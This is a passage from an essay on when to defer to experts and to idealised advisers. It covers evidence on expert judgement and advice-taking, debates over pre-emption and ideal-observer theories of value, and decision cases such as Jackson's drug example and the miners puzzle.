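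Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. A baby who is about to become seriously ill usually shows some early sign, and a nurse who suspects an infection soon finds out whether she was right. Researchers in the early 1990s found that some of these nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

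People who pick stocks do not meet the conditions for developing expert judgement. If public information could reliably show that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader therefore has few valid cues to learn, however long he works and however quickly he sees his results. Some traders will do well by luck and come to think they are skilled.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected those he suspected.

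The same person can be skilled at one task and not at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein point out that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially and yet be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. The saver could therefore take her adviser's opinion on the contract seriously and ignore him when he says that the market has undervalued the firm. He will probably sound just as confident about both, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

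This way of assessing experts avoids some of Levy's difficulties, because a novice can often find out how quickly practitioners learn of their mistakes without deciding which practitioner is right. But Kahneman and Klein are writing about intuition. An astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2130 without feedback about that date, because she can calculate it.

### Experts against formulas

Comparisons of experts with simple statistical formulas suggest that many professions fall short of the nurses' standard. Kahneman and Klein cite a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing clinicians' judgements with mechanical predictions, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

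A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps to explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician by estimating how much weight they gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model was based only on its clinician's own judgments, but it weighted the scales the same way every time, whereas people often reach different conclusions from the same information on different days.

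Experience seems to improve experts' judgement only slightly. The lecture slides *EBDM session2* summarise a 2015 meta-analysis by Spengler and Pilipis, in which experience improved the accuracy of clinical judgement by about 0.15 standard deviations.

The evidence does not show that a formula always makes the better adviser. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, defends the old finding in favour of statistics but stresses that it concerns problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. A question such as "what might go wrong if we release this moth?" has neither. The newer medical evidence is also less one-sided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a systematic review of 41 studies, compares clinicians with models that predict how patients will fare. Clinicians were about as good as the models,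 and sometimes better, at discrimination, which means giving higher risks to the patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who don't. However, 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so the review is better evidence that the question is open than that clinicians have caught up.

Good discrimination is also not enough if you want to use an expert's probabilities in a decision. A doctor could rank every patient's risk correctly and still estimate each risk at double its true value. The saver needs a calibrated adviser, meaning that things the adviser considers 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, points out that if you know a forecaster is calibrated, you can treat the forecasts as signals of the real chances. Real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but if you don't know in which direction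 they err, adopting their figures may still be better than keeping your own.

Results in politics were worse. Over about fifteen years, Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated and experienced experts. He reported in 2005 that their long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. As an illustration, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Tetlock's comparison doesn't quite establish that the task is impossible. It shows that expertise gave no advantage on his questions, but other people or methods might do better. It is still a strong reason not to hand a decision to someone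 merely because they know a lot about politics, even if we ignore consequences on a cosmic scale.

### How much weight people give to advice

Suppose you have found a good adviser. Psychologists study what people then do by asking them to estimate something, such as a distance or a price, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance they move:

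$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{adviser's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight of advice measures how far someone moves towards an adviser's view, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it entirely. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People gave more weight to advisers who were described as better, moving 32 per cent of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. On average, then, they moved less than halfway even towards advisers they had reason to think were good.

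How much this harms your accuracy depends on the adviser. Suppose the average squared error of your own estimates is 1, your errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither of you tends to guess too high or too low. If the adviser's average squared error is $a$, and you give the adviser's estimates weight $w$ and your own weight $1-w$, the average squared error of the combined estimates is $(1-w)^2 + w^2a$.

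| Weight you give the adviser | Your error if the adviser is as good as you ($a = 1$) | Your error if the adviser's is a quarter of yours ($a = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Moving 37 per cent of the way towards an adviser's estimate captures nearly all the benefit when the adviser is only as good as you are, but moving 48 per cent of the way towards a much better adviser's estimate leaves you with an error about two-thirds larger than necessary.

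Some of the caution about taking advice is understandable. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists several proposed explanations, including that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's, and that they stay too close to the first number they thought of. In the experiments in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people discounted advice less when they were less confident in their own estimates and when they trusted the adviser more. In one of those experiments, the weight of advice was only 0.24.

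Lack of information doesn't fully explain why people underuse advice. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers also told them about their own attributes and the adviser's. Advice made participants more accurate, and they adjusted to different advisers. But they still favoured their own judgement when its accuracy didn't justify this, and on average they missed 13 per cent of the accuracy they could have gained.

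### Whether your own reasons still count

If people cling to their own opinions even when they know better, perhaps they should set those opinions aside altogether. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's verdict pre-empts a person's own reasons, replacing them rather than adding to them. Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief. On her view, if you recognise someone as an authority on a question, her belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces your other reasons on the question. Lackey disagrees. She holds that expert testimony is evidence, possibly very weighty evidence, which you should consider along with everything else you know.

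Raz's main argument concerns track records. He considers someone who makes more mistakes than the authority over a range of cases. In each case she makes up her own mind first, then gives some extra weight to the authority's view if they differ. Sometimes this changes her mind, and in those cases she makes mistakes only as often as the authority. When she still disagrees, she makes mistakes more often than the authority. She would therefore do best to defer every time.

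Suppose the authority is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the person deciding whether to defer is right on 70, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the authority will be right on about 27 of these. If she kept her own answer on a random half of the disagreements, she would get about 10 fewer questions right than if she always deferred.

Lackey replies that the person deferring needn't pick at random. She could defer except where she is certain that the authority is mistaken. Defenders of pre-emption answer that if she can reliably spot the authority's mistakes about some claim, she is the better judge of that claim, and the other person was never her authority on it. This saves the principle but makes it much less useful. A patient wants to know whether to rely on her doctor, and it doesn't help to tell her that the doctor is an authority on exactly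 those claims that she couldn't judge better herself.

The same figures also give her a reason to keep considering her own opinion. On the 66 questions where she and the authority agree, they are right 63 times, or 95 per cent of the time. Where they disagree, the authority is right only 79 per cent of the time. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90 per cent confident in both cases. Suppose a treatment is worth having only if the diagnosis is at least 85 per cent likely to be correct. She should accept it if she had independently reached the same diagnosis as her doctor, and otherwise refuse it or ask for more tests. Raz's argument shows that she should never replace the authority's answer with her own in this example. But it is based only on whether answers are right or wrong, so it leaves out how her own opinion should affect her confidence.

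All of this assumes that her errors are independent. If she has read the doctor's textbook and understood a third of it, her agreement may be worth no more than that of the second doctor who only glanced at the notes. In that case her own reasons add nothing, and pre-emption gives the right result. Worsnip makes a related point about people with no technical training who try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. They are so far from being able to assess the evidence that giving their own verdict any weight is likely to make their conclusion less reliable.

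Supporters of pre-emption can also argue, as Worsnip presents it, that an ideal thinker might give expert testimony a great deal of weight and her own assessment just a little, but that real people overrate themselves and may do better with a simple rule of deferring. The table above gives this some support. When the adviser's squared error is a quarter of yours, adopting the advice outright leaves you with an error of 0.25. Weighing the two opinions improves on that only if you give the adviser more than 60 per cent of the weight, and people in the experiments gave good advisers 48 per cent on average. When the adviser is no better than you, though, deferring outright loses the whole benefit of a second opinion. Pre-emption works as a rule of thumb when the adviser is much more competent than you, as Zagzebski's authorities are supposed to be.

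Deference is harder to defend when the advice is outrageous. Elga says that if his forecaster is confident of snow tomorrow, he will be too, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. Philosophers debating pre-emption use the case of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's word replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds left for objecting.

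Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. The patient is more certain that she shouldn't take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to her health, so she should give up the belief about the doctor. Lackey asks how the patient could recognise the advice as absurd if she has already set aside her own reasons about the dose. A defender can reply that the patient sets those reasons aside only when deciding what dose to take, and may still use them to judge whether the doctor is reliable.

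That reply is consistent, but it indirectly lets the patient's own reasons count again, and it works best in extreme cases. Suppose she expected two pills a day and the doctor says eight, which is surprising but not absurd. She should become somewhat less sure that the doctor has read her notes correctly, and perhaps ask. Weighing all the evidence allows for this gradual loss of trust, whereas on the pre-emption view the doctor either is an authority on the dose or isn't. Trusting Alice about rain didn't require this choice. Worsnip adds that Lackey's objection is weaker against a broad consensus. It is hard to imagine nearly all genuine experts agreeing on something absurd, and science has established some very strange things.

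### Evidence the expert lacks

Elga specifies more precisely which of your own reasons you should keep. To treat a forecaster as an expert, in his sense, is to defer to both her information and her judgement. You defer to her information because you assume she has everything you have and more. Her judgement is the way she forms opinions from that information. In the cloud-seeding case, you stop deferring to the forecaster's information but still defer to her judgement.

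Elga uses examples about your own future self to show that lacking information and having poor judgment are separate problems. Joe had sushi for breakfast and knows that in a year he will have forgotten it. His future self will doubt that he had sushi, but that gives Joe no reason to doubt it now, because his future self will only have lost some information. He should believe what his future self would believe if reminded. Bob is out drinking and expects to be sure at midnight that he can drive well. More facts won't help him then, just as they wouldn't help the drunk forecaster.

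The saver might have information that her adviser lacks. Suppose she has just heard from her sister that the engineering firm's main rival has pulled out of the bidding. Her adviser, whose credence in a win was 0.3, would regard this news as four times as likely if the firm was going to win as if it wasn't. Hearing it would therefore move his odds from 3:7 to 12:7, a credence of about 0.63. At that credence, the shares have an expected value of about £895, compared with £300 for the savings account. If she simply copied his 0.3, she would choose the savings account, which her adviser would judge to be the wrong choice if he had heard the news.

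Her correction could be wrong in two ways. Her adviser may already know about the rival, in which case his 0.3 takes the news into account and she would be counting it twice. The factor of four also has to reflect his judgement, because that is what she trusts. The news looks good to her, but someone who follows the industry might suspect that the rival left because the client is about to cancel the project. So if she can reach her adviser, she should tell him what she has heard and ask again. If she can't, and has no idea how he would react, his original figure may be safer than her correction.

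Sometimes an expert has thought of a possibility that you haven't. Roussos considers this almost part of what it means to be an expert. His example is a weather app that gives a 30 per cent chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. To conditionalise on this forecast, you would already need a credence that a hurricane will hit London and a credence that the app will give exactly this figure, and you may never have considered either. Roussos proposes that you take the expert's figure directly as your new credence and adjust your other beliefs to fit, which also works when the possibility is new to you.

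This would help the conservationist who never considered that her moth might become a pest. If a biologist tells her there is a 25 per cent chance of it, she can adopt the possibility and the probability together. On the figures used earlier, the value of releasing the moth falls from 8.9 to −1.1, so she should go on uprooting the cactus by hand. Since she couldn't have tested the biologist on this question beforehand, her trust has to rest on something else, such as the biologist's record with other introduced species.

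## Deciding which idealisations to make, and why

The conservationist can look up how a biologist's past predictions turned out, but an ideal adviser has made none, so any reason to trust one has to come from how the decider specifies it. She must choose which of her own features to improve and how far. She also needs a reason why advice from that improved version of herself should count for her. Moral philosophers have argued over these choices since at least the 1950s, mostly while trying to explain what makes things good or right.

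### Three ideal advisers in ethics

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is, roughly, to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine what everyone involved would experience. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise like a normal person. Its knowledge must exclude ethical facts, because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong. Firth offered this as a theory of what moral statements mean. The observer is nobody in particular, so two people who disagree about whether breaking a promise is wrong disagree about how the same observer would react.

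Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives each person a separate adviser because he wants to explain what is good for that person. The adviser for a person A is A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his body, psychology, history and circumstances. A's objective interests are what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of those interests. Asking what A+ wants for himself would give odd answers, because A+ already has all the information there is and wants no more, while A may badly need some.

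Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. He would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids, so they are good for Lonnie.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith uses an idealised adviser to explain reasons for action. *Swimming Upstream*, a critique of Smith, summarises his view as the claim that a person has a reason to do something if and only if her ideally rational self would want her to do it. Being fully rational, for Smith, means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating correctly. Railton's A+ is faultless at finding means to ends, but Smith's adviser can also revise the ends, by making the person's desires more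 coherent and better justified as a set. Smith expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and he used this convergence to explain moral rightness.

Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, denies the theory's starting point, that what we have reason to do is what we would want to do if we were fully rational. Smith (2024) has also changed his mind about part of the theory. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he says that the book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticise intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake).

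These advisers can disagree about the same act. Suppose the only clear fluid within reach is in another traveller's bottle. Lonnie-Plus might well want Lonnie to take it, because he considers only Lonnie's own good. Firth's observer would presumably disapprove of the theft. Smith's adviser must say what Lonnie has most reason to do, all things considered. A decider who asks "what would my ideal self advise?" without saying which kind of advice she wants could get any of the three answers.

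### Enoch's question

If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and clean its mechanism. The time doesn't depend on the watch, so a better watch is more likely to show it correctly. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks us to imagine that the watch's reading determined the time. Whatever the watch showed would then be right, even with a flat battery, so we would no longer have this reason to improve it.

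Many ideal-adviser theorists think that value is like the time in the imaginary case. They are subjectivists, who hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her and don't merely detect what is good. Enoch challenges them to explain why they don't use the attitudes she actually has. Lonnie's craving for milk is an actual attitude, and calling it mistaken seems to assume that there is an independent fact about what is good for him. Subjectivists have an obvious reason to count actual desires, but those desires give hopeless answers. Idealised desires give better answers, but the reason seems to be that they are better at detecting what is good, which subjectivists can't say.

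Enoch isn't satisfied by the reply that idealising gives the right answers, since someone could rig any number of theories to do that. He also rejects an appeal to ordinary practice. When we're unsure whether something would be good for us, we do try to learn more and imagine it better, but Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that well-informed attitudes track values that exist independently. He does allow that a subjectivist could treat this belief as an error and offer the ideal adviser as a reform of our ideas about value. This is a large concession because, as Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, many leading subjectivists, including Railton, presented their theories in this spirit.

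Sobel's own answer is that idealising does improve our view of an independent fact, namely what an option would be like. For example, a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, and in a sense doesn't want the one she would get. Sobel compares the ideal adviser to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the taster clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure nobody can steer the result. Each precaution gives her a more accurate impression of the ice cream, and none depends on her already having a correct favourite.

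This reply is a good defence of giving the adviser more information. It doesn't obviously support other improvements theorists have proposed, such as making the adviser calmer, kinder or more consistent, unless these also help the adviser see what the options are like. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. Enoch was not persuaded even about information, and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

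Subjectivists can also point to colour. On a common account, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Norlin (1995) uses this comparison to explain why people find informed-desire theories of value natural. A banana under a red lamp is still yellow, even if things are yellow only because of how they look, so a fact can depend on some of our responses without depending on all of them. But people largely agree that daylight is the standard condition for judging colours, and they have no comparable standard for how long someone should reflect on her life, or in what mood.

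Another option is to leave people's basic desires as they are. Sobel describes Donald Hubin's view, on which only actual intrinsic desires count and information only reveals how to satisfy them. Lonnie already wants to feel better, and he needs to know that water will help and milk won't. Enoch would ask why intrinsic desires count and others don't, but Hubin's approach is enough for a great many everyday decisions, including Lonnie's.

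Railton is less exposed to Enoch's question than he first appears, though he doesn't escape it. He says that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. He compares this to radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might have credence one fifth that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate, but the physical facts make the chance one fifth, and her credence only reflects it. On this reading, Lonnie-Plus tracks what is good for Lonnie as a watch tracks the time. But Lonnie's craving for milk also has physical and psychological causes. If we ask why his good consists in the facts that favour clear fluids and not the facts behind his craving, Railton's answer refers back to what Lonnie-Plus would make of them, and Enoch can repeat his question.

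### Advice about consequences and advice about values

Much of this dispute is irrelevant when someone only wants to know what will happen. Whether milk will settle Lonnie's stomach doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so he has an obvious reason to prefer an adviser with more information and better reasoning. The same is true of the conservationist who wonders whether her moth will become a pest, and of Clifton's ideal reasoner when it estimates consequences.

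Suppose instead that the conservationist knows exactly what the moth will do. It will save a large area of farmland from the cactus and wipe out one native plant. She still can't decide, because she doesn't know how much the plant should matter to her, and more forecasting won't help with that. If she is a subjectivist, she needs a reason to let an improved self's concerns settle the question instead of her own. If she thinks the plant's value is independent of anyone's attitudes, she could use an adviser to detect it. She would then need grounds for thinking that the adviser's improvements make it better at detecting value, and she can't test the adviser on a case where the value is already known.

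Real decisions usually mix questions of fact with questions of value. A decider can roughly separate them by imagining that she knows everything each option would lead to. Any doubt she would still have is about values, and she should not assume that an adviser can resolve it just because the adviser is good at forecasting.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

If we idealise an adviser to get an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, the adviser must be capable of having that forecast. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each published doubts that this is possible. In Sobel's example, an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have would need to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. After the first few, the adviser would no longer be such a person. So gaining one piece of information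 can make another unavailable, and learning more facts about kissing would not restore it.

Rosati's version concerns whole lives. One taster can compare liquorice and peach ice cream because her tastes will be the same whichever she eats. But a life of sympathetic attention to others would cultivate feelings that a life of stubborn insensitivity would stifle, and someone would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. As Norlin explains the objection, an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer one.

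Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. We could also imagine a panel of selves, each of whom has lived one of the lives and reports on it. This avoids the first-kiss problem, but someone would still have to weigh the reports, and her sympathies would affect how she weighed them.

Omniscience raises a separate difficulty. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. You can't rationally deliberate about whether to do something if you are already certain you will do it and your certainty comes from something other than your own deliberation, such as complete knowledge of your brain. A rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, but an omniscient agent would have this kind of certainty about everything it was going to do, so it could never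 make up its mind.

Baker argues against theories like Smith's, which explain all reasons for action by what an ideal agent would do or advise. He leaves open whether Railton's narrower theory has the same problem. Baker thinks Smith can't fix the problem by giving the adviser only the relevant facts, because Smith uses the adviser to explain which facts are relevant to what we should do. Someone who only wants advice isn't trying to explain what reasons are, so she can leave out the facts about what her adviser will recommend and still get what she wanted.

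### Whether its opinion would matter to you

Rosati also argues that, even if the adviser is possible, what is good for you must connect with what you care about, and a fully informed self might not care about the same things. For example, a person who lacks empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs the empathy she lacks to understand how this makes her friends feel, and may then want her to stop for reasons she doesn't care about. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, and who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want her to. Loeb similarly objects that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the original person that its wishes seem irrelevant to her good.

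In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) gives the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. With full information, he might become a music lover and want his actual self to go. But if David has no feeling for music now, Zhuang finds it hard to see how going would be good for him.

It depends on whether the actual David would enjoy the festival once he was there. If he would, his present indifference is no objection. Sobel notes that parents tell children "try it, you might like it", and that travellers ask local people which restaurants are good. Neither piece of advice seems alien, even though the child does not yet want the new food. But if only the idealised David would enjoy the festival, the chocolate-hater's complaint applies. Railton's adviser can take account of this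 difference, because the facts it works from include the person's existing tastes and ability to acquire new ones.

That answer doesn't help when someone is choosing which tastes or feelings to acquire. Someone deciding whether to become more empathetic can't settle it by asking what would suit her as she is. But she may already have ideals about the kind of person she wants to be. Rosati argued that full-information accounts leave such ideals out, because they identify a person with her current motivations. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals can be among those motivations. An adviser who started from these ideals could then recommend empathy to a person who doesn't feel it but wishes she did.

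### Settling for an informed adviser

Most of these objections are to assuming complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three views about which preferences make you better off when satisfied: the ones you actually have, the ones you are able to form with accurate information and considered judgement, or the ones you would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends the second view, informed preferences, and describes the third as extreme and untenable. He says that information and consistency come in degrees, and that how much of them you need can vary with who you are and what you are choosing.

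Norlin suggested something close to this in 1995. He thought that if "full information" meant everything the person herself was capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. Lonnie could then have an adviser who knows about dehydration without knowing what it would be like to have grown up as someone else.

With such a modest idealisation, somebody has to decide how much information is enough. Fumagalli reports that critics of both informed and ideal preferences doubt whether anyone can choose the right standard without already making value judgements. That could be a serious problem for someone like Smith, who wants to explain reasons without presupposing any. It is much less serious for someone deciding what to do, who has to stop gathering information at some point anyway. She can ask which facts might plausibly change her choice, and specify an adviser who knows them.

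### When ideal selves disagree

Even an adviser with limited powers can turn out in more than one way. Railton, who recognised this problem, hoped to build the change from A to A+ out of many small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on what A wants. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he called "a big 'if'".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that the order in which an ideal self encounters things might matter a great deal. In one of his examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her ideal self is an egoist who thinks the book opened her eyes if she has read it, and an altruist who thinks it is a kind of brainwashing if she hasn't. If a second novel turned readers into devoted altruists,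 and whichever book came first made the reader immune to the other, two versions of her could read the same books and finish with opposite values.

Carlsmith is addressing subjectivists, who can't say that one of these selves is better at detecting the true values. If they choose the way of reflecting that the altruist endorses now, she may be torn about that too, or she may endorse one that she would reject if she knew where it led. Choosing the one that her ideal self would endorse is circular, like telling people who disagree about voting systems to settle it with a vote under the best system. It also isn't enough that the person who comes out of a process approves of it, since successful brainwashing would pass that test. Adding more checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years would be a good adviser, a hundred copies might catch something that the ten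 had missed, and the idea of an ideal self doesn't determine where to stop. Carlsmith concludes that there may be no fact about which ideal self has authority.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how idealising changes a person's options. It removes some, as when someone gives up her dream of being a famous athlete on learning that she would find the training boring and the public scrutiny unbearable. But it also adds a great many options that she had never considered but would love if she tried them. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants the usual things in life and also cares intensely about the environment. Fully informed versions of her might be happy as a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker or even an eco-terrorist. If a single ideal self can take in all these lives, it may find them equally attractive and give her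 no guidance. If no single self can, she has several ideal selves, and some of them will find each other repulsive.

Horne's solution is that Greenie's actual self is free to choose which ideal self has authority, so deciding what to do becomes partly deciding who to be. He recognises that this seems to undo the reason for idealising, since her actual self was the one who needed help. But idealising still helps, because every adviser she can choose between knows what the training, the island or the bank would really be like, so she won't pick a life because of a factual mistake. She does have to give up the idea that her values were already fixed and that idealising would reveal them.

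The disagreement may also be limited. Carlsmith points out that no remotely plausible ideal version of a person is likely to want to spend all her resources on eating bricks, so doing that would still be a mistake. Similarly, we can call some people bald without being able to say exactly how few hairs it takes.

### Specifying an adviser for a particular choice

Suppose Greenie has three job offers and imagines three advisers. The first is Greenie as she is now, except that she knows the facts about each job. The second can also vividly imagine living the life each job would bring. The third is like the second but lacks Greenie's desire for prestige, which Greenie wishes she didn't have. They rank the jobs as follows.

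| Job | Knows the facts | Also imagines each life vividly | Also lacks the desire for prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine biologist on a remote island | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Climate scientist in New York | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Investment banker in Brussels | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |

All three advisers put the bank last, so she can turn it down without deciding which of them to trust. To choose between the other two jobs, she needs to know why the advisers disagree. The second adviser ranked the island lower because it understood how lonely she would be there. That is a better forecast, so by Sobel's reasoning she should prefer the second adviser to the first.

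The third adviser moved the island back up because it doesn't care that the New York job is prestigious, not because it learned anything. Greenie wants prestige but wishes she didn't, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should automatically win. Greenie might decide that it should, because it reflects the kind of person she hopes to be. But she would be making that decision herself when she specified the adviser, so she shouldn't cite the adviser's ranking as independent support for it.

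Counting votes would hide this. The island wins two to one, but one of the votes for it comes from an adviser who underestimated the loneliness. She could also produce a different majority by imagining a few more advisers who like prestige. Averaging their opinions would require weights, and to choose them she would again have to decide how much authority each adviser has.

She also has to say what stays fixed. For a question about her own good, that would normally include her present tastes, her commitments to other people, and the abilities and money she actually has. Railton warns that giving someone the information needed to identify her interests may disturb the psychology it was supposed to reveal. An adviser who has imagined ten thousand lives might be bored by all three jobs, but Greenie couldn't infer from this how she would feel. So when an improvement changes the advice, she should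 check that it corrected a mistake rather than replaced her with somebody else.

If the advisers still disagree after she has corrected their factual mistakes and discarded the advisers who are strangers to her, there may be no further fact for her to find. The two jobs may be incomparable for her, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. A small pay rise in New York would break an exact tie, but it wouldn't settle a choice between incomparable jobs. She can then reasonably take either one, as long as she doesn't tell herself that her ideal self required it.

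## Using an ideal adviser's advice without copying its choices

Suppose the decider chooses as her adviser a version of herself who has all the relevant facts. She can't ask this adviser anything, so she tries to work out what it would do in her place, and then does that. An example published by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1991 shows how badly this can go.

Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a serious but non-fatal illness. Drug A would certainly cure him partially. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the fatal one, and she can't find out which it is in time. For illustration, let a partial cure be worth 80, a complete cure 100 and John's death −1,000.

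| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value for Jill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Give B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Give C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |
| Give whichever drug a fully informed doctor would give | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A fully informed doctor would never give A. If Jill rules it out for that reason and guesses between the other two, her guess has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. She should give A, even though she is certain that her ideal adviser wouldn't. The exact numbers matter little. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) uses 75 for the safe drug, 100 for the cure and −100 for death. The safe drug is still the better choice, because guessing has an expected value of 0.

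Jill should let the informed doctor decide if she can. Doing so is worth 100, as the last row of the table shows, so this adviser easily passes the power-of-attorney test. That is why copying its choice is tempting. But if the adviser is imaginary, Jill can't hand over the decision. She has to pick a particular bottle herself, and she doesn't know which one the adviser would choose.

Greenie, choosing between three jobs, could safely turn down the bank because every adviser she imagined preferred the island to it. Jill can't rule out drug A in the same way, because although another drug is better than A in each case, no single drug is better than A in both.

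The miners case has the same structure. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts as floodwater rises. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns. With the two shafts equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should therefore block neither, even though someone who knew where the miners were would block a shaft.

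*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the principle that if you ought to do something specific, you also ought to do the more general thing it is an instance of. We can easily rely on this principle without noticing when we move from "an informed adviser would tell us to block A, or else would tell us to block B" to "an informed adviser would tell us to block a shaft". But blocking the wrong shaft is also a way of blocking a shaft, and it would kill everyone.

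### What the adviser's answer would be worth

If Jill can telephone someone who knows which drug is the cure, she can achieve an outcome worth 100 instead of 80. The answer is therefore worth 20 to her, and she should call if the harm from asking, such as a delay that leaves John uncomfortable for a few hours, is less than that. Learning where the miners are would let the rescuers save one more life.

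Once she has the answer, copying it is exactly right. Her mistake would be to copy a choice that she had to guess.

The answer also has to be very reliable. Suppose the person on the telephone identifies the cure correctly 95 per cent of the time. Following that advice is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is less than the 80 from giving A, so Jill should give A. Following the advice is better than giving A only if it is right more than about 98 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, following it is worth 89, so the call is worth 9. (By Good's theorem, a free call can't be worth less than nothing, since she can always ignore it.) Jill would learn nothing from an adviser who told her only that some other drug was better than A, because she already knows that.

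### Why the likeliest choice can be the wrong one

Jill's case is unusual because she knows the ideal choice isn't A. More often, the decider has some idea which option the adviser would prefer, and it seems reasonable to go with the more likely one. G. E. Moore said something similar about duty in 1912. We never know all the consequences of an act, but he thought we could be justified in saying we ought to do it if it would probably turn out best.

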